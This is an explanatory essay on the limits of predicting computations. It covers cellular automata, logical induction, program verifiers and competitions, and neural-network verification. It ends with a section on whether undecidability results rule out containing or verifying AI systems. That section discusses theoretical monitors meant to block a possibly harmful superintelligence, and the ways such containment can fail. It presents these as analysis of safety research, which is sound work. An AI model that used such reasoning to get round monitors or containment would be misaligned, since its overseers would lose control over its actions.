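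P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Predicting a cell of Rule 110 after *t* steps is in P if we count *t* as part of the input's length, because running the automaton takes a number of updates proportional to *t*². The problem is also P-complete, which means that every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. So if a parallel computer with a reasonable number of processors could predict Rule 110 in only a fixed power of log *t* rounds, which is far fewer than *t*, it could speed up every problem in P in the same way. Rule 90 can be predicted this quickly because its 128 cells can be combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, which gives the answer after seven rounds.

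Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P do not allow such a speed-up, but nobody has proved it. Neary and Woods's result makes a drastic parallel shortcut for Rule 110 very unlikely, but a Predictor might still be able to halve the number of rounds or reduce it to its square root. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) therefore goes too far when it concludes from Rule 110's Turing-completeness that the only way to compute a cell's state is to simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts".

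Irreducibility is also different from undecidability, although Israeli and Goldenfeld use the two terms interchangeably in their longer paper. A cell's value after a million steps is decidable even if there is no faster way to find it than running all million. The undecidable questions about Rule 110 have no time limit. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) gives an example from Cook's work, which is whether a given central pattern will ever produce an "F", one of the moving patterns he labelled with letters.

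### Forecasting with less detail

A predictor may not need the value of every cell in a cellular automaton. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld searched for simpler automata that correctly predict the large-scale behaviour of complicated ones. Physicists call this coarse-graining, and they do the same when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of its individual molecules.

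The method divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and labels each block with a single symbol. It then computes what happens to a block over *N* steps for every possible content of that block and its two neighbours. The labelling succeeds if the labels of the three blocks always determine the middle block's new label, whatever details the labels leave out. The labels then form a cellular automaton of their own, and a Predictor who runs it gets exact forecasts of the labels with fewer cells and fewer steps. If the labelling fails in even one case, the method tries another labelling or block size.

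Rule 146, which produces random-looking patterns, is a good example. Under this rule, three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s in the row before, and from nine adjacent 1s three rows before. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three cells and label a block 1 if it contains three 1s, and 0 otherwise. A block will be labelled 1 after three steps only if it and both its neighbours are labelled 1 now. This is Rule 128, one of the simplest rules, in which solid stretches of 1s shrink steadily from both ends. A Predictor can therefore tell without running Rule 146 that a stretch of 300 ones will be down to 100 after 100 steps. But the forecast leaves out anything narrower than three cells, which is the scale of the random-looking activity.

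Israeli and Goldenfeld found a successful labelling for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, such as mirror images. They didn't know whether the method can't work for these rules or whether their search was too small. With only two labels, there are 65,534 non-trivial ways to label blocks of four cells and more than four billion ways to label blocks of five.

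The figure of 240 makes the method sound more powerful than it is, because a successful labelling may not make prediction easy. For Rule 110, one labelling of six-cell blocks gives two of the 64 possible blocks the same label and every other block its own, which leaves an automaton about as complicated as the original. Another labels the five-cell pattern 01010 as 1 and every other pattern as 0. Rule 110 never produces 01010, so the forecast is that every label after the starting row will be 0. Israeli and Goldenfeld add "however trivial" when they call this a predictable description. *Prediction* (2010) omits that qualification and reports that Rule 110 "becomes relatively simple and predictable".

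This matters because Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible. The forecast for Rule 146 is more informative, but that rule may have a shortcut anyway. In their longer paper, they therefore looked for a better example and found one in a 14-symbol automaton, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik, that can imitate every other cellular automaton. A labelling with four symbols correctly predicts three kinds of lasting structure in it and ignores everything more complicated. However, Albert and Culik left part of the rule table unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps by having the cell stay unchanged, which favours lasting structures.

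They also tested 10,000 random automata for each of many combinations of block size and number of symbols. As the blocks got larger, nearly every automaton had some block content that could occur only in its first few steps. Almost every automaton therefore has at least a trivial coarse description like that of Rule 110. But coarse-graining helps the Predictor only if one of the labellings that the rule allows keeps the information the Predictor needs.

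### Probabilities for unfinished computations

A predictor that can't finish a computation in time may still be able to assign a probability to the result, but ordinary probability theory doesn't explain how. Its rules require a statement to be at least as probable as anything that logically implies it, and every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before doing any calculation.

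*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs output, and revises them every day. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow but reliable process proves more and more theorems.

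The algorithm has to set prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A sequence of such prices is called a logical inductor. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling shares, and it is efficient if the time it takes to work out its trades for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader who bought one share a day would risk only the money spent before the proof appeared, and would gain 50 cents on every share after that.

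The algorithm finds such prices by going through a list of all efficient traders, adding one more each day. It gives each trader a budget and combines their trades, with less weight for traders further down the list. It then looks for prices at which the combined trades can earn at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because the traders must change their orders gradually as prices change.

Suppose a program takes a number *n* as input, runs for 2^*n* days, and then outputs Left or Right. It always outputs Left on even numbers, but there is no general proof of this, so the only way to prove it for a particular number is to run the program. A logical inductor will still learn the pattern and, for large even *n*, give "the output on *n* is Left" a probability close to 100% by day *n*, long before the run finishes. If it didn't, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share whenever the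 price was below, say, 95 cents, waiting for the proof, collecting at least 5 cents, and repeating this forever. The same is true of any series of provable statements that a program can write out quickly, however long the proofs are.

If half of the outputs are Left in the long run, and they have no pattern that an efficient trader could use, a logical inductor's probability for Left approaches 50%. It will also give a 10% probability that a very distant digit of π is a 7, provided such digits are as hard to predict as they seem. A Target can therefore be deterministic and still look like a coin toss to any observer with limited computing time.

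Garrabrant and colleagues also apply the algorithm to the halting problem. If someone can quickly write out an endless series of programs that all stop, a logical inductor learns to predict by day *n* that the *n*th program will stop, even if the program runs for far longer than *n* days. If the programs all run forever, it learns only to predict that the *n*th program won't stop within any given number of steps that can be computed from *n*. And if a program runs forever but the axioms can't prove it, the probability the inductor assigns to the program stopping does not approach zero.

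None of this contradicts the halting theorem, because the definition guarantees only that the probabilities for a given pattern will eventually stay within any chosen margin of error, without limiting how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general deadline can be computed. Suppose a program could compute, for any statement and any threshold below 100%, a day by which the statement's probability must have risen above that threshold if the statement is provable. A Predictor could then search for a proof while checking whether the statement's probability had missed any of these deadlines. If the statement is provable, the search would eventually find a proof. If it is not, its probability would eventually miss a deadline, because it settles somewhere below 100%. The Predictor could therefore tell which statements are provable, which the halting theorem rules out.

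Someone who looks up a probability on a particular day therefore can't tell whether the algorithm has learned the relevant pattern yet. The algorithm would still be a logical inductor if all of its probabilities for the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, since the definition concerns only what happens in the long run. The algorithm also uses computing time very inefficiently, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

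## How do program analysers predict behaviour despite the theorems?

Rice's theorem rules out a Predictor that accepts every program, always finishes, always gives a definite answer and is never wrong. A Predictor can avoid this limit by dropping one of these requirements or answering a narrower question. Engineers have built working program analysers based on each of these compromises.

### Sound analysis and false alarms

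A sound analysis is always right when it gives a positive verdict, but it sometimes outputs "don't know". Many sound analysers use abstract interpretation, a method that the computer scientists Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The analyser works through the program using descriptions of values instead of the values themselves. One of the simplest descriptions is an interval, such as "*x* is between 0 and 10".

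Take this program:

1. Set *x* to 0.
2. While *x* is less than 100, output Left and add 2 to *x*.
3. If *x* is greater than 101, output Right.

To find out whether the program ever outputs Right, the analyser looks for an interval that contains every value *x* can have at the start of a round of the loop. At first *x* is 0. After one round, the smallest interval that covers its possible values runs from 0 to 2, and after two rounds it runs from 0 to 4. Continuing this way would take as many rounds as the program does, or forever if the loop never ended. So when the upper end keeps growing, the analyser replaces it with infinity, a step the Cousots call widening.

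The analyser then goes through the loop again, starting from "0 or more". Only values below 100 enter the loop, so adding 2 gives a number from 2 to 101. Including the starting value of 0 makes the interval 0 to 101. Another pass gives the same interval, so *x* always stays within it. Since the loop ends only when *x* is at least 100, *x* must be 100 or 101 at step 3, and the program never outputs Right. The proof would take the same number of passes if the loop counted to a billion.

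Now suppose step 3 outputs Right if *x* equals 101. The program still never outputs Right, because *x* is always even and the loop ends at 100. But the interval contains 101, so the analyser raises a false alarm, reporting that Right is possible. An analyser that also records whether *x* is even or odd would avoid this, since 100 is the only even number left in the interval. Designers remove many false alarms by adding descriptions that suit the programs they care about, but by Valmari's argument, a method that never errs always leaves infinitely many cases unsettled.

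Those cases may not matter to a particular user. In 2003 Astrée, an analyser from the Cousots' group, automatically proved that the Airbus A340's main flight-control software, 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors such as division by zero. Astrée's designers had built it for that kind of control software.

### Proving that a loop ends

A termination prover tries to show that a program stops on every input. This is harder than the halting problem, because running a program can confirm that it stops on one input but not on infinitely many. No method can confirm termination for every program that always stops, so termination provers also have to output "don't know" sometimes, or run forever.

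Program analysers' main tool is the ranking function, a measure that gets smaller at every step and cannot get smaller forever. Suppose a program starts with a whole number *n* and subtracts 1 as long as *n* is above zero. Here *n* is a ranking function, because it gets smaller at every step and can do so only finitely many times before it reaches zero.

Other loops need a less obvious measure. Suppose a program has two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, and repeats the following until *x* is zero. If *y* is above zero, it subtracts 1 from *y*. Otherwise it subtracts 1 from *x* and asks the user for a new *y*. Nobody can say in advance how many rounds this will take, because the user may type a huge number every time. But the program always stops if the user always answers. Each round either lowers *x* or leaves *x* alone and lowers *y*, so the pair gets smaller in dictionary order, which compares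 *x* first and then *y*. Pairs of whole numbers cannot keep getting smaller forever in this order.

Nobody has found a ranking function for the Collatz program. The program starts with a whole number *n* and, as long as *n* is above 1, halves *n* if it is even and replaces it with 3*n* + 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, *n* goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4 and 2 to 1. If *n* starts at 27, it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Because *n* sometimes rises, it can't serve as a ranking function itself. By 2025 David Barina had checked by computer that the program stops from every starting number up to 2^71, about 2 × 10^21, but in 2026 it was still unknown whether the program always stops.

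Every program that always stops has a ranking function: the number of steps it has left. But for the Collatz program, proving that this number is always finite is the same problem as proving that the program stops. A prover needs a measure that it can show decreases without first proving that the program stops.

### Checking a limited number of steps

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, determines whether any input can make a program do something within *k* steps, rather than at any time. The analyser writes out the *k* steps as one logical formula and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true.

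Suppose a program reads a number from 0 to 50. At every step it multiplies the number by 3, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 256. It then outputs Right if the result is 0 and Left otherwise. With *k* = 1, the solver has to find an input for which 3 × input + 1 is divisible by 256. The only such number below 256 is 85, which is not an allowed input, so the program can't output Right in its first step. With *k* = 2, the solver finds the input 28, which becomes 85 after the first step and 0 after the second. The answer for one step was correct and complete, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the program never outputs Right.

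A single deduction may rule out billions of inputs, so the solver doesn't need to try them one at a time. It can still take impractically long when *k* is large or the formula is complicated.

A bounded check can sometimes help prove that a program never outputs Right, however long it runs. If the analyser also shows that no run lasts longer than *k* steps, the check has covered everything. The analyser can also try *k*-induction, which means proving that after any *k* steps in a row without Right, the next step cannot output Right either. Together with a check of the first *k* steps, this proves that Right never appears. However, *k*-induction fails for some programs that never output Right, so the analyser may again have to answer "don't know".

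### Languages in which every program stops

A language designer can also exclude the difficult programs. In a total language, every program stops on every input. A designer can ensure this by allowing only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin. Agda and Rocq, two languages for writing proofs that a computer can check, instead let a program call itself only on smaller data. Without this restriction, a program that never stops could pass as a proof of a false statement.

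The Linux operating system has a similar rule for small programs that users load into its core. It refuses to load a program unless it can establish that the program will end. Some of the programs it refuses would have been harmless, but a "don't know" is less of a problem here because the programmer can rewrite the program in a form that passes.

The diagonal argument shows that every total language cannot express some programs that always stop. One of them is the language's own interpreter, which runs any program of the language on any input. If the language could express its interpreter, a programmer could use it to write a program that, given its own text, would have to output the opposite of what it outputs.

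Totality doesn't make every question decidable either. For any ordinary program *p*, a total language can express a program that reads a number *n*, runs *p* for *n* steps, and outputs Right if *p* has stopped by then. This program always stops, but deciding whether some input makes it output Right would mean deciding whether *p* halts.

### Writing the program and its proof together

The theorems apply to a Predictor that must handle any program it is given. Programmers can choose to write a program whose behaviour they can prove. A computer then checks the proof line by line, a process that always finishes, so only finding the proof requires ingenuity.

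The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices). In *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues described how they wrote a mathematical specification of what the kernel should do in response to every request, then proved that its 8,700 lines of C never do anything the specification doesn't allow. The kernel therefore never crashes, and every request to it finishes. To keep the proof manageable, they avoided several features of C, such as jumps to an arbitrary line.

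The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including the development of reusable tools, while designing and writing the kernel took about two. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly, that the hardware worked as described, and that about 600 lines of assembly code and the start-up code were correct. Later work removed the compiler assumption for one type of processor by checking the translated code itself. The proof does not show that the programs running on the kernel are correct, although the kernel can restrict what a faulty program can damage.

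### How often automatic tools succeed

Few projects can afford 20 person-years of proof, so it matters how well the automatic methods do alone. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the largest comparison so far. Its main part consisted of 36,402 tasks, each a C program with a question about it. A tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. These are the results of the winner in each category:

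| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the program reach a forbidden point? | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) | 2 | 0 |
| Can it misuse memory? | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 (92%) | 0 | 2 |
| Can a calculation exceed the largest storable number? | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 (82%) | 0 | 0 |
| Does it always stop? | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 (83%) | 1 | 0 |
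| Programs that do several things at once | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 (80%) | 1 | 3 |
| Parts of real software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 (44%) | 0 | 0 |

Together the six winners solved only 68% of the tasks, but they gave nine wrong answers out of about 25,400. They did worst on the real software systems, which include Linux device drivers. No single tool matched the combined result. UAutomizer, the overall winner, solved 45% of all tasks, with seven false alarms and three wrong proofs.

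The scoring encourages this caution. A tool gets 2 points for a correct proof and 1 for finding a real violation, but loses 32 for a wrong proof and 16 for a false alarm. Either kind of answer raises a tool's expected score only if it has a better than 94% chance of being right. For many questions, a tool must also supply a "witness", such as the interval from 0 to 101 in the example above, and another program must confirm it. For a proof, this must happen within 5 minutes, because the organisers want checking a proof to be much easier than finding one.

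The witness rule makes some tools look weaker than they are. In the termination category, PROTON gave another 162 correct answers that no checker confirmed. With these included, it gave correct answers for 90% of the programs.

A program analyser can be useful even if it gives only one kind of answer. Goblint, which relies on abstract interpretation, earned all its points in the overall ranking from proofs. It proved 10,364 programs correct in 24 hours of processor time, with no wrong proofs. UAutomizer proved 11,686 in about 200 hours, with three wrong proofs.

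A tool not built for these questions can do far worse. The detailed results from SV-COMP (2026) cover a family of 6,789 programs, none of which can reach the forbidden point. Infer, an inactive entry whose developers took no part, scored −104,028 on them. Each false alarm loses 16 points, so Infer must have wrongly flagged at least 6,502 of these programs.

The winners' low error rates probably make them look more reliable than they are. Before the final run, the organisers repeatedly run the tools on the tasks and share the results, so teams can fix the mistakes they find. The tools may make more errors on programs their developers have never seen. A newcomer, iekke, raised 44 false alarms and gave 22 wrong proofs but still came third in the category for programs that do several things at once. The organisers also need to know the right answer to each task, which excludes questions like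 Collatz that nobody can settle. Nearly half of the tasks about forbidden points come from the one family that Infer failed on, so the 56% figure depends heavily on which tasks people happened to contribute.

### Neural networks

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, that calculate weighted sums. In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once, so the calculation always ends after a fixed number of steps. A Predictor therefore never has to check whether the calculation stops, but may want to know whether any input leads to an unwanted output.

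Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. A network with inputs *a* and *b* has three neurons in its middle layer, P, Q and R. Each passes on its sum if it is positive and otherwise outputs 0. The final output is 0.24P + 0.84Q + 0.97R + 0.07. If *a* and *b* are between 0 and 10, the neurons behave like this:

| Neuron | Sum | Passes on its sum when |
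|---|---|---|
| P | 0.33*a* + 0.2*b* | always |
| Q | −0.1*a* + 1.13*b* | *b* is more than about 9% of *a* |
| R | 1.03*a* − 1.03*b* | *a* is greater than *b* |

Bollig says it isn't clear what this network computes. For inputs 3 and 2 it outputs 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it outputs 9.026. This suggests that it outputs roughly the larger of the two numbers.

Once we know which neurons are on, the output is a sum of multiples of *a* and *b*, and its largest error is easy to find. When Q is on, the output is always within 0.07 of the larger input. When Q is off, the error can reach 0.853, as it does for inputs 10 and 0, where the network outputs 10.853. Checking every case is certain to reveal this error, which someone who tried only a few inputs could easily miss.

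A network with 300 such neurons has up to 2^300 combinations of on and off, too many to check one by one. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete for networks of this type. This means that one can quickly check a proposed bad input, but a method that quickly settled every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The problem is still decidable. Katz and colleagues built a solver that avoids most of the combinations and used it to prove properties of an experimental collision-avoidance system for aircraft, made up of 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Bollig's notes also cover recurrent networks, which can feed their output back in for any number of steps. For these, even the question of whether the network accepts any input is undecidable.

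The best current tools combine ideas from ordinary program analysis. They calculate intervals or similar bounds for all neurons at once. If the bounds are too loose to prove the property, the tools split the problem into cases, for example with a particular neuron on or off, and calculate tighter bounds for each. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) compared seven tools in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and α,β-CROWN, which works this way, came first. The competition still used the collision-avoidance networks but also included VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

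The size of a network matters less than what the question covers. A typical question in the competition is whether small changes to one image can change the network's label for it, so a proof for one photograph of a dog doesn't cover another. Whoever proposed a set of questions chose how long the tools had for each one, and the limits for a set could total no more than six hours.

On each set of questions, the competition gives the best tool 100 points and the others points in proportion, so a tool can score 100 even if it left most questions open. Mistakes are also harder to count here than for ordinary programs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second has to produce an input that causes the violation. A wrong proof can therefore pass as correct if no other tool finds such an input.

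A correct proof may also fail to apply to the network as it runs on a computer, because many tools treat the calculations as exact while computers round their results. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2020 that an attacker can exploit this difference. They found small changes to images that altered a network's label even though a verifier had certified that no such change existed. PyRAT, which came third in the 2025 competition, accounts for rounding. NNV, which came fifth, also has a method for larger networks that provides only probabilistic guarantees.

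### Stating the property

To prove that a program behaves well, someone must first define good behaviour mathematically. This is easy for a property such as "never divides by zero" but much harder for many tasks people give to neural networks. Bollig points out that nobody can write down exactly which pictures show a dog, and that the network would probably be unnecessary if someone could.

Verifiers therefore prove substitute properties that are easier to define. One of Bollig's examples is fairness, meaning that a network's loan decisions do not depend on sensitive features. A designer could formalize this by requiring that changing only an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the decision. But a network could meet that requirement and still treat ethnic groups differently on the basis of their postcodes, so a valid proof would not establish what most people mean by fairness.

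A proof also needs a model of everything the program interacts with, and that model may be wrong. Beyer and Strejček complain that even C and Java lack a clear formal definition of what their programs mean. The physical world can be even harder to model. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight, because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space reserved for it. Engineers had left that calculation unprotected because they judged that the number would stay small. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path did keep the number small, but Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster.

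To prove that the program steering a delivery robot with Left and Right "does no harm", someone would have to define harm, including whether it covers a delayed parcel or a frightened passer-by, and model how people in the corridor will react. Both are difficult. They could instead prove something narrower, such as that the robot always stops when its sensor reports an obstacle within two metres. That proof would still be valid if the sensor could not detect glass and the robot drove into a glass door.

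## Do the undecidability results apply to AI systems?

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no program could tell in every case whether a superintelligence is about to cause harm, even if someone had defined harm precisely. Their theorem is correct, but it is about all possible programs. Applying it to a particular AI system requires a further assumption, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

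### The containment argument

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligence as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as its input and then acts on the world. Their argument has five steps:

1. To contain R, a second program must block it whenever running R on D would harm humans, and allow it otherwise.
2. For any program T and input I, someone could write a program that runs T on I in isolation and then carries out a harmful action. This program does harm if and only if T stops on I.
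3. A method that detected harm for every program and input would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.
4. A superintelligence can run any program that a universal machine can run, its input can include any such program, and it has at least one harmful action available.
5. Therefore, no single algorithm can contain a superintelligence in every case.

Steps 2 and 3 are the reduction behind Rice's theorem. Step 4 is the added assumption, which Alfonseca and colleagues justify by saying that a superintelligence's program and the state of the world are both arbitrarily complex.

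Containment in this sense requires the second program to prevent harm and also to let every harmless run go ahead. A program could prevent all harm by blocking everything, or by using a sound analysis and blocking whatever it couldn't prove harmless. The theorem rules out neither approach, although it implies that the sound analysis will block some harmless runs. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case "we have to deal with an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate", but all of these errors could be false alarms.

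They also doubt that formal verification can help, since it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. They say a superintelligence would use a Turing-complete programming language and take in the state of the world. The language is a weaker obstacle than they suggest, because a Turing-complete language can also express predictable programs. C is Turing-complete apart from its memory limits, yet the seL4 team proved how their C kernel responds to every request. The point about inputs is stronger, because nobody has a mathematical model of the whole world to use in a proof.

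Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts with an empty tape, eventually stops, and leaves at least as many symbols on the tape as any other such machine with the same number of states. In 2021 the best known five-state machine left 4,098 symbols after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody could be sure it was a busy beaver, because about 40 other machines seemed to run forever but had not been proved to. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and proved that no five-state machine can beat that record. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every number of states, but people were still able to identify one for five states.

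### Particular programs and arbitrary inputs

In its reply, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues that engineers want to know about particular programs, not arbitrary ones. It notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. It also argues that engineers could in principle build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary.

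Predicting the behavior of a single AI system can still be undecidable, because the universal machine is also a particular program. If an AI agent runs any program its users send and outputs Right when that program stops, no algorithm can predict for every program whether the agent will output Right, even though the agent's own code never changes. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program so that their theorem covers a single machine.

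The reply therefore depends on the second point, which is stronger than CSER suggests. An AI can run arbitrary programs and still be predictable in the respect that matters. Suppose the agent runs any program its users send, for as long as the program takes, but has no instruction that outputs Right. It can simulate every Turing machine, but we can easily predict that it will never output Right. Or suppose it can output Right but stops every program after a million steps. A Predictor can then find out what any message leads to by running a copy of the agent.

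Even if a system can run any program and can do harm, whether it will do harm is undecidable only if the harm depends on the result of a computation that has no limit. Alfonseca and colleagues build this dependence into the program they use in their proof, but their assumption about superintelligence doesn't guarantee it.

CSER also compares AI systems with people, who could carry out any program with paper and a pencil but have reasons for choosing which ones to carry out. Hardly anyone would call people "unpredictable in principle". The comparison is reassuring about typical behaviour, but it doesn't cover an AI whose inputs come from someone hostile. CSER does not claim that AI systems will be easy to predict, and it calls the unintended consequences of complex programs a great potential source of risk.

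### Are present AI systems Turing-complete?

A language model reads a text and produces a likely next word or part of a word. It adds this to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a single transformer working in this way can reproduce the results of every Turing machine on inputs of any length. The transformer is allowed to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer.

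A transformer that calculates with a fixed number of digits, as real models do, provably can't even add arbitrarily long sums. In the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, every extra "+ 1" changes the right answer, so the transformer must tell any two lengths apart. But rounding eventually makes the numbers that mark each symbol's position repeat, and it can also reduce the weight given to a single symbol to zero.

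Qiao and colleagues show that even with unlimited precision, changing one symbol in an input of length *n* changes the transformer's final scores by at most about 1/*n* times a constant and a power of log *n*. A transformer that must prefer its chosen word by some fixed margin will therefore fail on long enough inputs. They leave open whether a transformer with unlimited precision and no required margin is Turing-complete. They also cite a proof by Qian Li and Yuyi Wang that transformers of constant size are Turing-complete under other assumptions, so whether transformers are Turing-complete depends partly on how one defines them and what one lets them do.

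The result is different for a language-model agent, which runs a model in a loop with tools and an external memory. In the agent that Qiao and colleagues define, one transformer reads the memory and decides whether the work is finished. If it isn't, a second transformer works out the next small change, a simple tool writes it to the memory, and the loop repeats. Qiao and colleagues prove that for any Turing machine, one can build an agent of this kind that simulates it, using one round of the loop for each step of the machine. If the machine is universal, one fixed agent can run every program.

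This theorem is about agents that someone could construct with numbers chosen for the purpose and that make no mistakes. Trained models make mistakes, and a single wrong step can be enough to spoil the imitation of a Turing machine. On 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations each, an agent built from the language model GLM-4.5-Air got 83% right, compared with 73% for the model alone. The agent chose the wrong next operation in 60 cases and miscalculated in 66.

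Many agents can write code and run it reliably on an ordinary computer, so they don't need to imitate a Turing machine themselves. Apart from limited memory, these agents can already run arbitrary programs, as the containment argument assumes. Whether they can take harmful actions based on the results depends on what their designers allow them to do.

### What unlimited memory contributes

The agent that Qiao and colleagues construct needs memory roughly proportional to the number of steps it takes, so it can run forever without repeating itself only if its memory can grow without limit. A real agent has finite storage, even counting everything it can write to, so a Predictor could in principle list all the states it can reach.

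With one terabyte of storage, however, the number of possible states has about 2.4 trillion digits, so checking every state is impractical. Predicting what the agent will do therefore still depends on whether it has some structure that makes a shorter argument possible.

The problem also becomes undecidable again if the guarantee has to hold no matter how much memory someone adds later. Suppose an agent works the same way with any amount of memory and simply stops if it runs out. If it would output Right with unlimited memory, it would do so after a finite number of steps, using only a finite amount of memory, so it would also output Right with that finite amount. The agent therefore stays safe with every finite amount of memory exactly when it stays safe with unlimited memory.

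### The cost of verifying a transformer

Without a loop or growing memory, the questions can be decidable but still extremely hard. *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) studies transformers that read a text once and answer yes or no. At each position, each attention layer picks out only the position with the highest score. Language models instead take a weighted average over many positions, so this is a simplified model of them.

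The most basic question about such a transformer is whether there is any text for which it outputs "yes". If "yes" stands for an unwanted output, a safety engineer would want to know the answer. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that this question is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, as is the question of whether two such transformers always give the same answer.

EXPSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows at most exponentially with the length of the question, such as 2^*n* bits for a question of *n* characters. As with P-complete problems, every problem in the class can easily be translated into any EXPSPACE-complete problem. A version of the time hierarchy theorem for memory rules out any polynomial-time method for EXPSPACE-complete problems, whereas someone may still find a fast method for NP-complete problems, such as checking the feed-forward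 networks in the previous section.

The proof relies on the fact that a small transformer can check a very long text. Suppose a text must consist of numbered blocks: 0000, 0001, 0010 and so on up to 1111. A transformer can check the numbering by comparing each block with the one before it, and reject the text if there is any mistake. If the numbers have *N* binary digits instead of four, the transformer needs to be only slightly larger, but the shortest text it accepts has 2^*N* blocks.

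The transformer can also compare each block with the most recent earlier block that has the same number. It can therefore check a text written in rows of 2^*N* blocks, where each row records a Turing machine's tape one step after the row before. It outputs yes only if the record has no mistakes and ends with the machine accepting. To find out whether any text produces a yes, a Predictor has to find out whether a machine with 2^*N* squares of tape ever accepts, which is as hard as any problem in EXPSPACE.

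A tape with 2^*N* squares can hold a counter that goes up to about 2^(2^*N*), so the shortest text for which the transformer outputs yes can be at least that many characters long. For *N* = 8, this is about 10^77 characters. If someone tested the transformer on every shorter text, it would output no each time.

This worst-case result shows that any general method must be extremely slow on some transformers. The proof uses transformers designed to check enormous counters. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that one restricted type is easier to verify and suggest looking for others. They say the evidence is mixed on whether training can produce such compact transformers.

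The proof also uses texts far longer than any language model can take as input. If the question covers only texts that fit, anyone can check a proposed bad text by running the model on it. The problem is then no harder than NP-complete problems, though even those can be infeasible to solve when the model is large.

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, cites this theorem to support his claim that alignment, the goal of making AI systems act according to human intentions or values, "is not solvable". He also cites Agarwal's result that verifying alignment is NP-hard for feed-forward networks and undecidable for Turing-complete designs. But he acknowledges that these are worst-case results and do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. They count against a general procedure for certifying alignment, which is a narrower conclusion than the one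 in his heading.

### Building systems that always stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They conclude that engineers should build alignment into a system's design instead of trying to verify it afterwards. Engineers would start with a finite set of parts proven to have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They could build infinitely many systems this way, and each would have the property because of how it was built.

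A feed-forward network always halts because it has a finite number of layers and each one finishes. A similar guarantee is possible for alignment if someone has already written a "judge", a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. If the network and the judge both always finish, engineers can put the judge after the network and replace every output it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then never produces an output that the judge would reject.

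The guarantee is only as reliable as the judge, and Melo and colleagues say that defining one is the main difficulty. A judge that checks one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several. For example, each move a delivery robot makes may be acceptable, but together they may leave it blocking a fire exit.

A language model that stops after each reply can still become part of an agent that never stops, because each reply may trigger another. Melo and colleagues propose either a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of rounds or a design that is certain to reach a final state it can't leave. They argue that halting makes a system's alignment decidable but does not make the system aligned.

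Even if a program is guaranteed to stop, a question about it can still be undecidable if its inputs can be of any length, as the example of total languages showed. Melo and colleagues avoid this in their main example by fixing the length of the input, which leaves a finite number of cases to check. A fixed limit on the number of steps has the same effect, because a program that takes at most a million steps can read at most a million symbols.

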